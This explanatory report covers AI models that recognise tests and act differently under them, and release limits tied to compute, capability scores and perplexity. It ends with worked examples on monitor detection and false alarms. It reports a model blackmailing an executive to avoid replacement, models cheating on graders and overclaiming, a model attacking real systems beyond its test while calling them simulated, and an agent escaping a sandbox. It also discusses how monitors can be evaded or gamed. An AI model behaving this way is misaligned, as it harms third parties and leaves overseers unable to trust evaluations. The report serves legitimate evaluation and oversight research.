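In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, they asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test.

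This is a large difference, but the researchers didn't choose what the model believed in each run. More careful reasoning in some runs might have led the model both to notice the artificial set-up and to decide against blackmail.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, varied the information directly. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The test was a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. Half the comparison used the ordinary prompt. The other half began with one extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

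| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Telling Fable 5.1 that it was being tested made little difference. This fits peralice's finding in an earlier post that models often keep cheating even when the test is obvious. Four days after that post, Fable 5.2 behaved differently.

Recognition of the test could account for most of the difference between Fable 5.2's 34% cheating rate without the line and Fable 5.1's 57%. Fable 5.2 presumably suspected a test in some runs even without the line. If it did so in 43% of runs, and cheated in 7% of those, it must have cheated in about 54% of the others to reach 34% overall, which is close to Fable 5.1's rate. This is only an illustration, because the 43% comes from a different test.

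Across peralice's whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, and Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task that happened to have a flawed scoring system, it exploited the flaws. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the two models differ greatly only on tasks that look like honeypots.

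peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested one hint in one environment because the runs were expensive, and softened the post's title after a reader's comment. An explicit announcement is also an unusual thing to find in a prompt. Fable 5.2 may have read it as a reminder to follow the rules, in which case the drop to 7% would partly measure obedience.

### Changing recognition during or after training

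In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against covert action, such as secretly withholding information. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a varied set of tests, but the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. They concluded that the model's recognition of tests might explain part of the fall.

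Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* how Anthropic has tried to reduce test recognition inside the model. The company's researchers look in the model's internal activations for signs that it has recognised a test without writing that it has. They suppress those signals while the model works and compare its behaviour with and without the suppression. Suppression made Mythos Preview behave slightly worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, the next model they tested this way, it increased deception by more than it had in earlier models.

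A slight effect is fairly reassuring, because it means most of Mythos Preview's good conduct survived when the researchers weakened its recognition that it was being tested. How reassuring depends on how much of that recognition they removed. If they removed only a tenth, a small change in conduct could correspond to a large change in real use. The test can also overstate the effect, because interfering with a model's internal activity can make it behave worse for reasons unrelated to recognition. The comparison therefore needs a control in which researchers disturb unrelated signals equally strongly.

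In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues tested whether suppressing a model's recognition of tests makes it behave as it would in use. They trained a model to have a harmless habit of adding type hints, which label the kinds of data in a program, when it believed it was being evaluated. It usually left them out otherwise, so the researchers knew how it would behave in use. When they suppressed its recognition of the test, it wrote code as though it were in use, even when the prompt contained an obvious sign of a test.

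The researchers tested the method on a habit they had deliberately planted in the model. The result is encouraging, but they had used a known procedure to create the habit, and it concerned programming style. A model that had learned over a long training run to be careful around possible tests might store that knowledge in many places, so suppressing one signal might leave the others active.

### More realistic tests

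Developers can also try to build tests that models can't recognise as tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that this requires realistic data and tool responses, because a model can notice inconsistencies. A model may recognise a test from a sandbox that has a company's email but no spam, or from a database in which every customer signed up on the same day.

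Replaying real conversations avoids much of the need to invent test scenarios. In December 2025, OpenAI described a version of this in which it takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has a new model write a replacement. The user's words are real, so the prompt has no clumsily invented details for the new model to notice. The method is suited to finding common faults in conversation, but it is less useful for rare, serious ones, since users rarely give a chatbot an opportunity for sabotage. It is also hard to extend to agents. If a new agent issues a different command from the old one, the records contain no reply to it, so someone has to invent one.

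Better data also can't remove every sign that a situation is a test. Situations in which a model could do great harm unobserved are rare in ordinary work and common in alignment tests. A capable model that knows this could reasonably suspect that any such situation is a test, however realistic its details.

Suppose a model meets a temptation to misbehave in one of every 10,000 real tasks and in half of its alignment tests, and that tests make up one task in 1,000. Out of ten million tasks, about 1,000 real ones and 5,000 tests then contain a temptation. Before considering any details, the model should give odds of five to one that a temptation is a test. If it behaves well only when it judges that it is probably being tested, these odds would make it behave better in real use too, and the test result would be closer to the truth. The danger is that details of the tasks may let the model distinguish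 real temptations from tests.

### When recognition makes little difference, or makes things worse

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

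Mythos 5 often justified attacking people by reasoning that they were part of the simulation. If that reasoning influenced what it did, recognising the test made its conduct worse, because it attacked people it might have left alone had it thought they were real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), a study for AISI, tested that excuse by replaying the task in simulated copies of the original environment. The model again gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks (AISI, 2026).

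What Mythos 5 wrote about being in a simulation probably did not determine whether it attacked. It may have been justifying something it was going to do anyway. A developer who excluded every run in which the model voiced suspicion, on the grounds that it was only playing along, would have thrown out much of the evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, and advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that nothing is real. However, the replays were also simulations, so Mythos 5 might not have believed the statement that the target was real.

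Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often stated that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognising the test. They had much the same evidence, which suggests that the replays can't settle the question either.

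A model's mistaken belief about a test can do damage by itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An evaluation partner had correctly told the models that they were in a test, but had also told them that it was a simulation without internet access. In fact, a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

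In tests that assign the model to attack, then, the two-rate example can be reversed, with the model attacking more often when it thinks it is being tested. If a model attacks in 20% of the cases it takes for tests and 1% of those it takes for real use, and it recognises 96% of tests, the reported rate is about 19%. A trigger set at 5% would stop this model, even though it would attack in only 1% of real use if it never mistook real use for a test. If it makes that mistake 10% of the time, it attacks in 2.9% of real use.

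### What release rules would have done

The behavioural audit gave little warning of the July incident. In the June system card, which *claude fable 5* reproduces, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, about as good as Opus 4.8's and better than every other earlier Claude model's. It also reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions while internally aware that they were transgressive, and that it showed significant rates of evaluation awareness. A rule that blocked models that did worse in the audit than most of their predecessors would have let Mythos 5 through.

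Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents that occurred outside the planned measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the Mythos 5.2 card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk was still low.

Searching records of what models have already done is useful but can miss incidents. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth because the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. It then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no further case of similar severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a meaningful incident rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no way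 to reach an outside system.

A release rule could instead limit how much a model's behaviour may change when it recognises a test. The developer would run each scenario with and without a hint that it is a test, and hold back any model whose results differed by more than, say, ten percentage points. In peralice's experiment, this rule would have stopped Fable 5.2, with a gap of 27 points, and passed Fable 5.1, with a gap of 4, even though Fable 5.1 cheated more under both conditions. The rule measures only consistency, so a model that always behaves badly would pass. Judging each model by the higher of its two cheating rates avoids this problem and would rank Fable 5.2 (34%) ahead of Fable 5.1 (57%), though 34% still understates Fable 5.2's cheating if the model suspects a test without the hint.

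Capping the recognition rate would be worse. Developers could meet the cap by building more realistic tests, which would help, or by training the model not to mention its suspicions, which is easier and would hide the problem. Mythos 5 already recognised some tests without saying so. AISI warned in December that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, and monitors commonly rely on a model's written reasoning. If a later model's voiced recognition fell from 96% to 10%, the developer would need to look inside the model to learn whether it had stopped noticing tests or stopped mentioning them.

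## Limits on AI progress tied to compute, test results or perplexity

Most rules for powerful AI models depend on how large or capable a model is, regardless of how it performs on alignment tests. The simplest rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

### Legal thresholds on compute

A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about

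6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate smaller models or change the threshold. The usual American threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above that threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, uses the same threshold.

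Compute appealed to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can roughly check it against spending on chips, and very few companies can afford a lot of it. More compute had also reliably produced more capable models. Training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, so the EU's threshold was just below GPT-4's compute and the American threshold was above that of every known model.

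In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many had taken far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which exceeded the training compute of every model that existed in 2023, was therefore too high to cover some of the most capable models three years later.

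Compute thresholds become outdated mainly because training methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year for the same result, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would need to know how fast methods were improving, and companies rarely publish that. Compute thresholds also exclude the operations a model performs while answering, so a model can improve by reasoning for longer without getting any closer to the threshold.

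The practical gap may be smaller than it looks. California places some duties on any developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish said how many Claude models fell below 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's presumption may cover them all.

Crossing either compute threshold triggers legal duties but doesn't stop training. The laws also don't set a level of safety that a model must reach before its developer continues. The amount of compute determines which developers must do safety work, and people must then judge whether that work is good enough.

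### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Companies' own policies tend to set thresholds based on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. To test for this, evaluators might have novices simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates.

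Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included AI research among these abilities since October 2024. From March 2025, the policy set two levels for it. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher level if it could cause a dramatic acceleration, defined as two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate within a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years' growth in one year would therefore be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

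The policy also specified safeguards. At the lower level, Anthropic needed strong security against theft of the model and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The higher level required even stronger security. Like Yudkowsky's 2001 design, the policy covered both AI progress and safeguards, but its safeguards were a list of controls and an argument that somebody at the company had to find convincing.

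To see how close a model was to the lower level, Anthropic gave it tasks such as speeding up a program or training a small model, and compared the results with what a skilled person could achieve in several hours. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had exceeded most of those marks, and Anthropic concluded that the tests could no longer rule out the threshold. The tests could show that a model was unable to replace a researcher, but not that it was able to, since a model that can manage a few hours of research might still be unable to do the rest of the job.

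Tests usually fall out of use once models score close to the maximum. Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, once a standard exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

Anthropic then relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The employees knew the model well, but METR judged the staff survey in the company's February risk report weak evidence. Employees also have a stake in the answer, since a "yes" would create expensive obligations for their employer.

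Anthropic changed the obligations in the same month. Earlier versions of the policy had committed it to hold a model back until the required safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment with regular risk reports, outside review and published safety goals. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. The argument is serious, but it would have been just as serious in 2024. The threshold lost its automatic consequence at about the time the tests stopped showing whether a model had crossed it.

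In April 2026, Anthropic began to track the pace of progress with a capability index for Mythos Preview. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain the method, item response theory, which places every benchmark's difficulty and every model's ability on one scale. Anthropic can then score a model from whichever tests it has taken, and add harder tests as old ones become too easy.

An index doesn't determine where the threshold should be. The 2025 definition of a dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the pace. METR's October estimates of Anthropic's pace included values above and below that threshold, and METR used a baseline other than the 2018–2024 average.

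### Do concrete red lines drift from the risk?

For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities. They defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response" from developers or governments if crossed. Bodkin and colleagues report that 14 of the 25 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. The researchers were split on whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured more transparency.

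One of these researchers argued that the more concrete a red line is, the more decoupled it becomes from the risk, though this was not a finding of the survey. Compute thresholds support the argument, since a line at 10²⁶ operations is very concrete and some frontier models now fall below it. "Can automate an entry-level researcher" stayed much closer to the risk, but by 2026 neither Anthropic nor METR could say with certainty whether the latest models had crossed that line. The meaning of such a vague line depends on who applies it, which in this case is a company with a product to release.

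The argument is weaker against a limit that is regularly updated. A fixed limit becomes outdated as methods improve, but a regulator with good data could adjust it. Companies would have to supply that data, which may be why transparency was the more popular option.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that is as exact as compute but depends on what a model has learned. It comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each token, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

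perplexity = exp(average loss).

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 0.693. The average loss is 0.497 and the perplexity is about 1.64, so the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between 1.64 equally likely options. A loss of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 1.65, and 0.4 gives 1.49. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Since either number determines the other, a limit on loss is also a limit on perplexity.

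In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that companies should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It also reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If these losses use natural logarithms, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options for each token.

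Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt shared limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

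They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of a training sandbox. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The post gives no value for the first limit, and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

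### A sudden change of pace

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, leaving out an unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

The faster rate greatly shortens the time companies have to prepare before reaching a limit. Suppose that in December 2025, with OpenAI's released models still near 0.90, companies had agreed to stop at 0.85 until their monitoring improved. OpenAI would have had more than two years to prepare at the old rate, but less than four months at the rate that began in February. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

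The faster pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the company fixed its problems, applied its accumulated ideas and used computing power it already had. gw considers this the leading explanation and faults METR for leaving it out. The average rate gives this some support. If the 0.76 model dates from the autumn of 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until then, roughly twice METR's earlier rate instead of seven times.

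A limit on the level of loss works the same way whichever explanation is right, but a trigger based on how fast loss changes might slow the company just as a one-off catch-up was ending.

The graph's shape could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the acceleration.

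### The case for one continuous number

Loss has some advantages over the successive measures in Anthropic's policy. It changes gradually and hasn't hit a ceiling as MMLU has. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, grants that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete. A developer can also calculate it during training, before the model is in use. This is useful because companies have powerful models that they haven't released. Anthropic's loss curve includes three of them, from August, September and November 2026, and a rule that applied at release would not have affected them.

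Unlike compute, loss reflects better training methods. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, it moves further from a compute threshold but stays just as close to a loss threshold. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR analysts, called perplexity a natural basis for limits.

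Loss may also avoid the problem of models that recognise tests. A newly pretrained model only assigns probabilities to the next token of a fixed text, and doesn't choose whether to take a password or write malicious code. According to OpenAI, written reasoning doesn't lower perplexity, so letting the model reason at length first doesn't change its loss.

None of this shows where to set a limit. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. In hindsight, OpenAI can associate a loss of 0.76 with new mathematics, but nobody knows what a model with a loss of 0.69 will be able to do. A company would have to choose the limit based on how much uncertainty it could accept.

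### Kaplan's objections

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure any of this. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the relevant scores from Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
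| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also scored differently (130, 133 and 140) despite having nearly the same loss.

Loss and ability have also changed at different rates. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. Then in 2026 loss fell quickly, but two capability indices stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, whereas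 a model taking a benchmark can write pages of reasoning. A trigger based on how fast loss falls would therefore have stayed inactive for most of 2023–2025 and fired in 2026, when the indices showed nothing unusual.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow AI progress, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the frontier gained 10 points a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would gain about 5. The result changed little whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result applies to the leading companies' models at all, which is far from certain.

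Halving the pace would greatly help people trying to improve monitoring. But Ivanov's data come from years when nobody had capped perplexity, so developers divided their effort between pretraining and everything else. Under a cap, they would move people and computing power to reinforcement learning, and the 52% could rise. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, because lower loss went with greater ability while companies were free to pursue both, and limiting how far loss can fall changes what they pursue. The 52% could instead fall if reinforcement learning on a fixed base ran out of easy gains.

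Kaplan thinks the shift to reinforcement learning would be dangerous in itself. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model rewarded in a flawed environment can learn to exploit the flaw, and it has less opportunity to learn such habits from predicting text. So a cap meant to allow more time for safety work could push companies towards the part of training that most often produces bad behaviour.

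Companies could also use the waiting time to invent better training methods, as Lorica notes from Anthropic's reply. They would then apply all of them at once when the limit loosened. gw's account of OpenAI's 2026 models describes roughly this pattern, though no cap caused it.

The other objection is that loss is easy to game. A company would want a high loss, because that keeps it under the limit. Kaplan argues that a company could change how it trains a model to raise the measured loss without changing the model's ability, and that this would cost almost nothing. For example, if the test text was computer code, the company could leave similar code out of pretraining and teach it afterwards. The format of the test text also affects the loss.

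How much gaming matters depends on the pace of progress. If a company inflates its loss by 0.02, it gains 11 months at the old rate but only about seven weeks at the new one. An auditor with access to the training data would have some chance of noticing, but without such an auditor, the measure relies on the company to report its loss honestly.

### One limit for several companies

A limit shared by all companies requires a measure that is comparable across their models. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that loss per token depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.8 and its perplexity is 2.23. If the other splits it into 200, its loss per token is 1.0 and its perplexity is 2.72. A limit of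 0.9 on loss per token would stop one model and allow the other.

This problem is easy to solve by dividing by the number of characters instead, which gives both models a loss of 0.2 per character. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each tested their models on their own code, and oaoage reports that outsiders can therefore compare only the slopes of the two curves. Companies could agree on a shared text, but a public one would leak into training data and lower everyone's loss, while a secret one would require somebody to hold it and run every company's unreleased models on it.

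Mowshowitz is content for now to follow each company's models over time. That is enough to spot an acceleration, but not to set a common limit. Companies could instead each agree not to lower their loss by more than, say, 0.05 from its level on a given date. This would avoid comparing losses between companies, but it would preserve the leader's advantage, so the others might well refuse.

Kaplan proposes to keep loss as one measure and also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. His proposal answers Mowshowitz's complaint, made four days earlier, that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but hadn't named a concrete alternative. Using a capability score as well as loss would have caught o3, but it would also bring back the problems of tests that become too easy and models that detect when they are being tested.

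### How would anyone measure adequate monitoring?

These precise limits all concern how capable a model is. Altman and Brockman say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Pachocki refers to a milestone in understanding and monitoring. OpenAI hasn't said what number, test or judgement would show that a company had reached that milestone. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has attached limits to its existing figures on oversight of AI research.

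One candidate for such a limit is a measure developers already use: how well a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can tell what the model is doing. Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's own tests found "a substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra could be monitored this way, compared with earlier models. A rule that allowed no decline would have held back Astra. OpenAI instead released the model with additional monitoring, which may have been adequate, but the company made that decision itself without a threshold agreed in advance.

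A seeded test could supply such a threshold. A company might have to show that its monitors catch 95% of planted misbehaviour, with few false alarms, before it trains a model with a loss below 0.70. But it would have to run the test on existing models, with a loss of, say, 0.76, and Astra shows that a new model can be harder to monitor than its predecessors. The company could instead pause training when the loss reached 0.70 and test the unfinished model. Even that result might not hold after reinforcement learning, which affects how a model writes its reasoning.

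Kaplan's proposal to measure the ability to evade monitoring has a related weakness. Testers would ask a model to hide something from a monitor and record how often it succeeded. A low score could mean that the model couldn't hide it, or that it didn't try hard. A company would also get the same credit for a weaker model as for a better monitor, so it would need to report results for both.

Some proposals use delays, which don't require measuring AI progress. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day as Altman and Brockman's post. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to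 improve later ones. A plan by Lifland and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues mention, would make such a delay compulsory and cap the compute companies use to make AI more capable.

An outsider can check a waiting period with a calendar, and a company can't shorten it by adjusting a test. But 14 days is short at the current pace. At METR's rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss falls by 0.006 in that time, less than a tenth of the drop from 0.76 to 0.68. The wait also ends after 14 days whether or not anyone has learned anything new about the model.

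## Setting a trigger on an imperfect measure: a worked example

A trigger can be useful even if its measure is often wrong, as long as its designers know roughly how often. Suppose a team oversees an AI that rewrites its own code, like the system in Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal, and makes 1,000 changes a day. The team wants the AI to slow down or stop when its reviewers no longer catch harmful changes. The team and its figures are hypothetical, except for the detection rates, which come from Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

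### Correcting the count for missed problems

Suppose the AI has made 50,000 changes, 50 of them harmful, and somebody has reviewed and approved the whole batch. If the reviewer's detection rate is d, about 50 × (1 − d) harmful changes are left. A counter that resets on approval shows zero whatever d is. A corrected counter subtracts only the fraction d, so N reviewed changes still count as N × (1 − d).

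| Reviewer | Detection rate | Harmful changes left | Resetting counter | Corrected counter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 47 or 48 | 0 | 47,500 |
| People on average | 13.6% | about 43 | 0 | 43,200 |
| Automated check | 89% | 5 or 6 | 0 | 5,500 |

With a limit of 50,000, an AI that nobody reviews would stop after 50 days. If people review everything and catch 13.6% of the problems, the corrected counter rises by 864 a day and stops the AI after 58 days, only eight days later. With the automated check, the AI could run for about 455 days.

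To bring the corrected counter down, the team has to review old changes again in a different way. It can't estimate the share of changes that both reviews miss just by multiplying their miss rates, because reviewers, especially AI checkers built on the same model, tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's study, 10.4% of dangerous commands got past both people and the automated check, slightly more than the 9.5% that multiplying gives.

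These detection rates were measured on shell commands and may not carry over to changes in an AI's own code, where harm may be much harder to see. They may not even carry over to other shell commands. Anthropic reports that its check missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, and warns against treating this as the miss rate on real traffic. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found far more misses when an early version of the check was given deliberately ambiguous tasks. The team in this example therefore needs to measure its own detection rate with seeded tests.

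### How many alarms would be real

Suppose oversight lapses in 2% of weeks, and the team's alarm catches 80% of lapses but also goes off in 5% of sound weeks. Over 1,000 weeks, it goes off in 16 of the 20 lapsed weeks and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only about one alarm in four marks a real lapse, because sound weeks are so much more common. People often overlook this, a mistake known as the base rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns of it in systems that look for damage to structures.

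Now suppose that reviewers or the AI find ways to game the measure, and the detection rate falls to 30%.

| Over 1,000 weeks | Before gaming | After gaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lapses caught, out of 20 | 16 | 6 |
| False alarms | 49 | 49 |
| Weeks with an alarm | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Alarms that are real | about 1 in 4 | about 1 in 9 |
| Chance of a lapse in a week without an alarm | 0.4% | 1.5% |

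A manager who tracks the number of alarms would see a slight improvement at most, because a drop from about 3.4 alarms a year to 2.9 is far too small to notice in a single year. The manager would have to investigate each alarm to learn that fewer of them were real, and even then would need years to be sure.

A false alarm rate of 5% may also be optimistic. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested AI models as monitors that had to decide whether an agent had done something its user ought to know about. False alarm rates ranged from 12% to 88%. In one setting, a monitor caught 80% of the relevant cases with a false alarm rate of 16%. At those rates, the team's alarm would go off in 17% of weeks, and about one alarm in eleven would be real.

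Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The alarm is worthwhile if the benefit of catching a lapse outweighs the harm from the false alarms that come with it, about three per lapse before gaming and eight after. An interruption can do little harm. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), where AI supervisors could step in while an agent worked, one supervisor intervened in 8 of 25 runs that were going to succeed, but this hardly affected the results. Stopping a whole project for a week is much more disruptive, and a team that has sat through several needless stops will want to raise the threshold or turn the alarm off.

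An alternative is to set a limit on the false alarm rate first and then see how much the alarm can catch. *CURA* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, by applying a running statistical test to their behaviour. Under the same limit, it caught more failures than a rule that reacted to long runs. For half of the team's alarms to be real at an 80% detection rate, the limit would have to be about 1.6%.

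### How many planted errors are enough

The team decides to plant 20 harmful changes a week among the 7,000 real ones. If reviewers approve a planted change, the team removes it before it takes effect. If reviewers catch 10 of the 20, their estimated detection rate is 50%, but the 95% interval is roughly 30% to 70%. With 50 caught out of 100, the interval is about 40% to 60%, and with 200 out of 400 it is 45% to 55%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted changes.

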